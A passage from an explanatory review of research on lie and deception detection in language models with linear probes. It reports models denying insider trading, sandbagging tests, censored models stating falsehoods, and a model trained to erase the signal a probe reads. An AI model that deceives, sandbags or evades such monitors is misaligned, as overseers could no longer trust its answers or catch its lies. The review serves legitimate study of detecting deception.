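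Ying and colleagues repeated the analysis using only questions the model had first answered correctly and got much the same result. The answers counted as lies in that version are certainly false, but the model may still have come to accept them as true.

However, a probe fitted to sycophantic answers scored above 0.95 on new ones, and a single probe fitted to all the kinds of data did about as well as the best specialised probes. So the activations differ between answers the model kept and answers it switched to. The difference might reflect whether the answer is true, a trace of the model's first choice, or the model's doubt about the new answer. Sycophancy is closer to everyday deception than lying under orders is, but it is less certain that a sycophantic model is lying.

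The probe fitted to everything also seems to detect something the model makes little use of. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting most of the directions specific to one kind of truth from the activations slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while subtracting the general direction slightly reduced it.

### Predicting where a probe will work

It would help to know in advance which kinds of lying a probe covers. Ying and colleagues found that the similarity of two probes' directions predicts how well one will do on the other's data, provided the measure ignores directions in which the activations hardly vary:

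similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first with a variance of 1 and the second constant. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) then rank all statements identically, because for each probe the second number adds the same amount to every statement's score. The formula gives these probes a similarity of 1, while their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8.

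This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It may also explain how Roger found so many directions that all worked despite being at right angles to each other. But calculating it requires a probe fitted to the new kind of data, which requires labelled examples of the lies one wants to catch.

### When telling the truth breaks the role

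When Ying and colleagues asked the model to play a dishonest person and counted true statements as lies, probes fitted to plain facts scored close to chance. The reverse experiment was more informative, with a probe fitted to the dishonest-role data scoring about 0.28 on plain facts. If the probe had learned only the literal truth of statements, its reversed labels would have given it a score of 0, and if it had learned nothing useful, it would have scored 0.5. This intermediate score suggests that literal truth was part, but not all, of what distinguished the statements in the role.

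Neither kind of statement in this experiment meets all four conditions for a lie. The user asked for falsehoods, so a false statement misleads nobody, and a true statement doesn't contradict what the model takes to be true. The test shows how a probe responds when truth and expectation conflict, but not how it would respond to deception.

### Base models and chat models

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model through further training. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models in the Llama family. Probes fitted to four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in both the 70B and 8B base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. Ying and colleagues conclude that chat training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of untruth.

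Two Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers used a setting that keeps a probe's weights smaller, so the size of the effect depends on the fitting method. Even so, a probe that does well on a base model may do worse after chat training. None of the models in the first CCS experiments had been through present-day chat training.

### Models trained to withhold facts

Censored models give false answers that no researcher designed. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies two Qwen3 models that their developer had trained to censor topics politically sensitive in China. When a user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly. The researchers tested the models on 90 such questions and checked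 their answers against more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

The models evidently contain many of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on honest answers to questions unrelated to the censored topics, the share of facts it stated over ten attempts at each question rose from 26% to 73%. The model could not have learned those facts from the fine-tuning data.

The researchers also showed each model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The censored models judged this nearly as well as an uncensored one. This too shows what the models can judge, but in a different context from the one in which they gave the false answer. A probe on the activations of the false answer gives evidence about what the model computes while giving it.

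The probes in this study were supervised. Casademunt and colleagues fitted them to 306 pairs in which the model's reply was the same and only the user's instruction differed. In one pair, the reply correctly states that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user asks for "factual and accurate information" in one version and "false and inaccurate information" in the other. Because the reply is equally true in both versions, the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations.

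When applied to censored answers, the probe did nearly as well as the model's own classifications in the smaller model, and less well in the larger one. Casademunt and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. A more cautious conclusion is that the activations for a censored falsehood resemble those for a statement the model was instructed to make inaccurate. This is still interesting because nobody instructed the censored models to be inaccurate when they answered.

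The test somewhat favoured the probe. The researchers chose the probe's layer and the wording of its instructions using several datasets, including one with answers about the censored topics. They also left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed.

The models may not be lying. Training may have taught them to produce an approved text whenever certain topics come up, with no aim of misleading the reader. Even if the developer had that aim, it doesn't follow that the model does. The behaviour could well be closer to an opossum playing dead, which is an automatic response to a threat, than to a poker player bluffing on purpose.

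### Deception in pursuit of a goal

Other experiments give a model something to gain by deceiving. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, against company policy, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model may deny it. In another, the model does badly on a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested supervised probes on both in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They fitted the probes to pairs of honest and dishonest responses and to role-play scenarios in which deceiving was useful. The best results were AUROCs above 0.96. But the probes sometimes flagged honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play.

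These are deception probes, which try to detect when the model is being deceptive but, unlike truth probes, do not reveal what the truth is. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe of the same type to Gemma 2 9B. They prompted the model to pretend to be honest or deceptive, then gave it factual statements with the last five tokens removed, so that the probe could not simply detect whether a statement was true. On ten deception datasets, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. It did best where the prompt explicitly told the model to lie. On sandbagging it scored 0.518, close to chance.

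Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the two prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of layer accounted for 2.7%. When the researchers picked the best wording for each dataset after seeing the results, the average AUROC rose to 0.797. Probes fitted to labelled examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe could therefore read the information, as it could in the quirky models, but training it on examples of one kind of deception did not enable it to find that information in another.

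The difference between instructed and uninstructed deception can be larger still. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) split deceptive responses from two Llama models by whether the prompt contained an added instruction to deceive. Supervised detectors had an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed deception. On uninstructed deception, detectors fitted to the model's own responses scored 0.61 in the 8B model and 0.72 in the 70B model, while those fitted to responses from elsewhere scored 0.54 and 0.53.

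In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover reports much better results on deception that the model chose for itself. A direction fitted with labels separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC of 0.84 in the smallest of four models and 0.92 to 0.97 in the other three. These scores come from comparing responses within the same scenario, which removes differences between scenarios that could confuse a detector in practice.

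A detector may work less well on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on. Researchers at Anthropic collected lies that models produced themselves in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to classify them. These detectors are whole language models rather than probes. Fine-tuning raised their AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but their AUROC on other kinds was only about 0.70 to 0.75.

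### Methods without labels

Researchers have run far fewer tests of this sort on unsupervised probes. Ying and colleagues compared earlier probe designs, including CCS, with their own, and report that none of the earlier probes generalised to sycophantic lying. They also plotted activations along the directions of greatest variance and found true and false statements intermixed. That is a bad sign for any method that searches for truth among the largest differences, but CCS and the principal-component probe use differences within contrast pairs, where truth may be more prominent.

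A method closer to the principal-component probe did better. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the activation at the end of each option. The main version of the probe uses the average difference between the activations for the right and wrong options, on questions that the model answers correctly when honest. It then picks the option that scores highest. With four options, knowing that the model's answer is false doesn't reveal which of the other three is right.

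In a model trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a trigger, this probe identified the right option 85% of the time. On questions the model could not answer even when honest, the probe was right about 30% of the time, close to guessing. In a similar model built by other researchers, it reached 93%.

Dingeto also tried a version that finds its direction without labels. It subtracts the average of the options in each question and takes a principal component of what remains. This version was right 81.2% of the time on general exam questions, against 82.5% for the version with labels, and 78.8% against 85.4% on cybersecurity questions. However, Dingeto used labels to help choose the component, and doesn't state whether the model was hiding its answers in this comparison. The result shows that truth can be prominent enough to find almost without labels, but it doesn't clearly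 show that this remains so when a model conceals the truth.

Dingeto got a more worrying result by training a model to give wrong answers without the trigger and to remove the difference between right and wrong options that the probe relies on. The probe's score fell to 34%, about the same as for unknown questions. New probes, including an unsupervised principal-component probe and a nonlinear one that read several layers, did no better. Yet the model chose the right option only 11% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so it must still have identified the right option somewhere. This is a single model that a researcher trained specifically to defeat the probe. Nothing suggests that models do this on their own, but a deceptive model with information about the probe would have a reason to.

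Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used a different measure on a bluffing game. The prompt told the model that it had to make the user believe something false in order to win, and the model invented the lie itself. Nyoma arranged the activations for all the tokens in a table and calculated how much of their variation remains after removing the eight strongest patterns:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (the sum of all σ)

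Each σ measures the strength of one pattern. The idea is that a model has more complex activations when it lies while knowing the truth. For each fact, Nyoma compared the lie with a truthful answer to a teammate. The lie had the higher value for all 24 facts in one model and all 11 in another.

The samples are small, and the model was still told to deceive, although it chose its own words. The measure also covers the prompt, which differed between the two conditions. In a separate experiment, Nyoma made the prompts equally long by padding the honest one with a repeated "Note:", and the lies still had higher values. But a repeated word adds length without much variety, so this doesn't rule out an effect of the wording. The measure only indicates which of two answers is the lie, so it can't recover a truth that neither answer contains.

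### Why deliberate deception is hard to label

To show that a detector catches deliberate deception, researchers need examples that are certainly deliberate deception and others that are certainly honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough such examples.

One reason is that models play along with fiction. In a widely used test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as in a novel. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been writing dialogue for a character who lies, without trying to deceive anyone itself. The same doubt applies to the trading bot,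 because its prompt gives the model a name and an elaborate persona.

A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under questioning and was hard to talk out of it, whereas it dropped the fictional roles almost every time they told it to stop role-playing. They think Gemini had in some sense accepted the new identity. If so, its claim to be Qwen was mistaken rather than dishonest.

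In another test, a user says that the correct answer to a biology question will help to build a weapon and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A competent liar trying to prevent harm would hide that aim. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to refuse within the format that the user demanded.

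Wrong labels can distort a detector's score in either direction. Suppose that a dataset counts 100 answers as lies, but in 50 of them the model had honestly changed its mind. A perfect lie detector would rank the 50 real lies above every honest answer, and would have nothing by which to tell the other 50 from honest answers. Its AUROC would be

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

so it would look mediocre. Conversely, if all the supposed lies come from prompts with a villainous character, a probe that only recognises such characters would look excellent.

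A model sometimes writes out a plan to deceive before it answers, which shows that it is lying on purpose. Smith and colleagues accept such statements as good labels for current models. However, a dataset built this way contains only deception that the model has spelled out, so a detector trained on it might learn to recognise the words of the plan. It could then miss a model that deceives without writing out a plan, which is where reading the activations would be most useful.

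### The case for testing prompted falsehood first

One response is to try the easier task of detecting statements that the model takes to be false. Smith and colleagues regard this as promising but incomplete. A model that lies has to make such a statement, so a reliable detector would catch lies as well. Researchers can also get a model to make these statements much more easily than they can get it to deceive deliberately. But fiction and changes of belief make the statements hard to label too, and a model can deceive without saying anything it takes to be false, for example by telling only the convenient part of the truth.

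These tests bear more directly on the original claim about CCS than on deception detectors in general. A detector of deceptive intent could reasonably not flag a model that follows an order to give false answers, because the model may have no intent to deceive. But a truth probe is supposed to track what is true, so if its reading follows the model's answer when a prompt asks for falsehoods, it has failed at its task whether or not the model was really lying.

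Researchers can also run this test with some precision by using questions the model answers correctly in an honest context and scoring the probe against undisputed facts.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a detector that succeeds on prompted falsehood may respond to something that only such prompts produce. The large gap between instructed and spontaneous deception in the Llama models illustrates this problem. Smith and colleagues also point out that different kinds of deception need not share any internal mechanism. They don't rule out that a detector fitted to simple cases will generalise to complex ones, as has often happened elsewhere in machine learning, but they object that nobody can check whether it has without trustworthy examples of complex deception.
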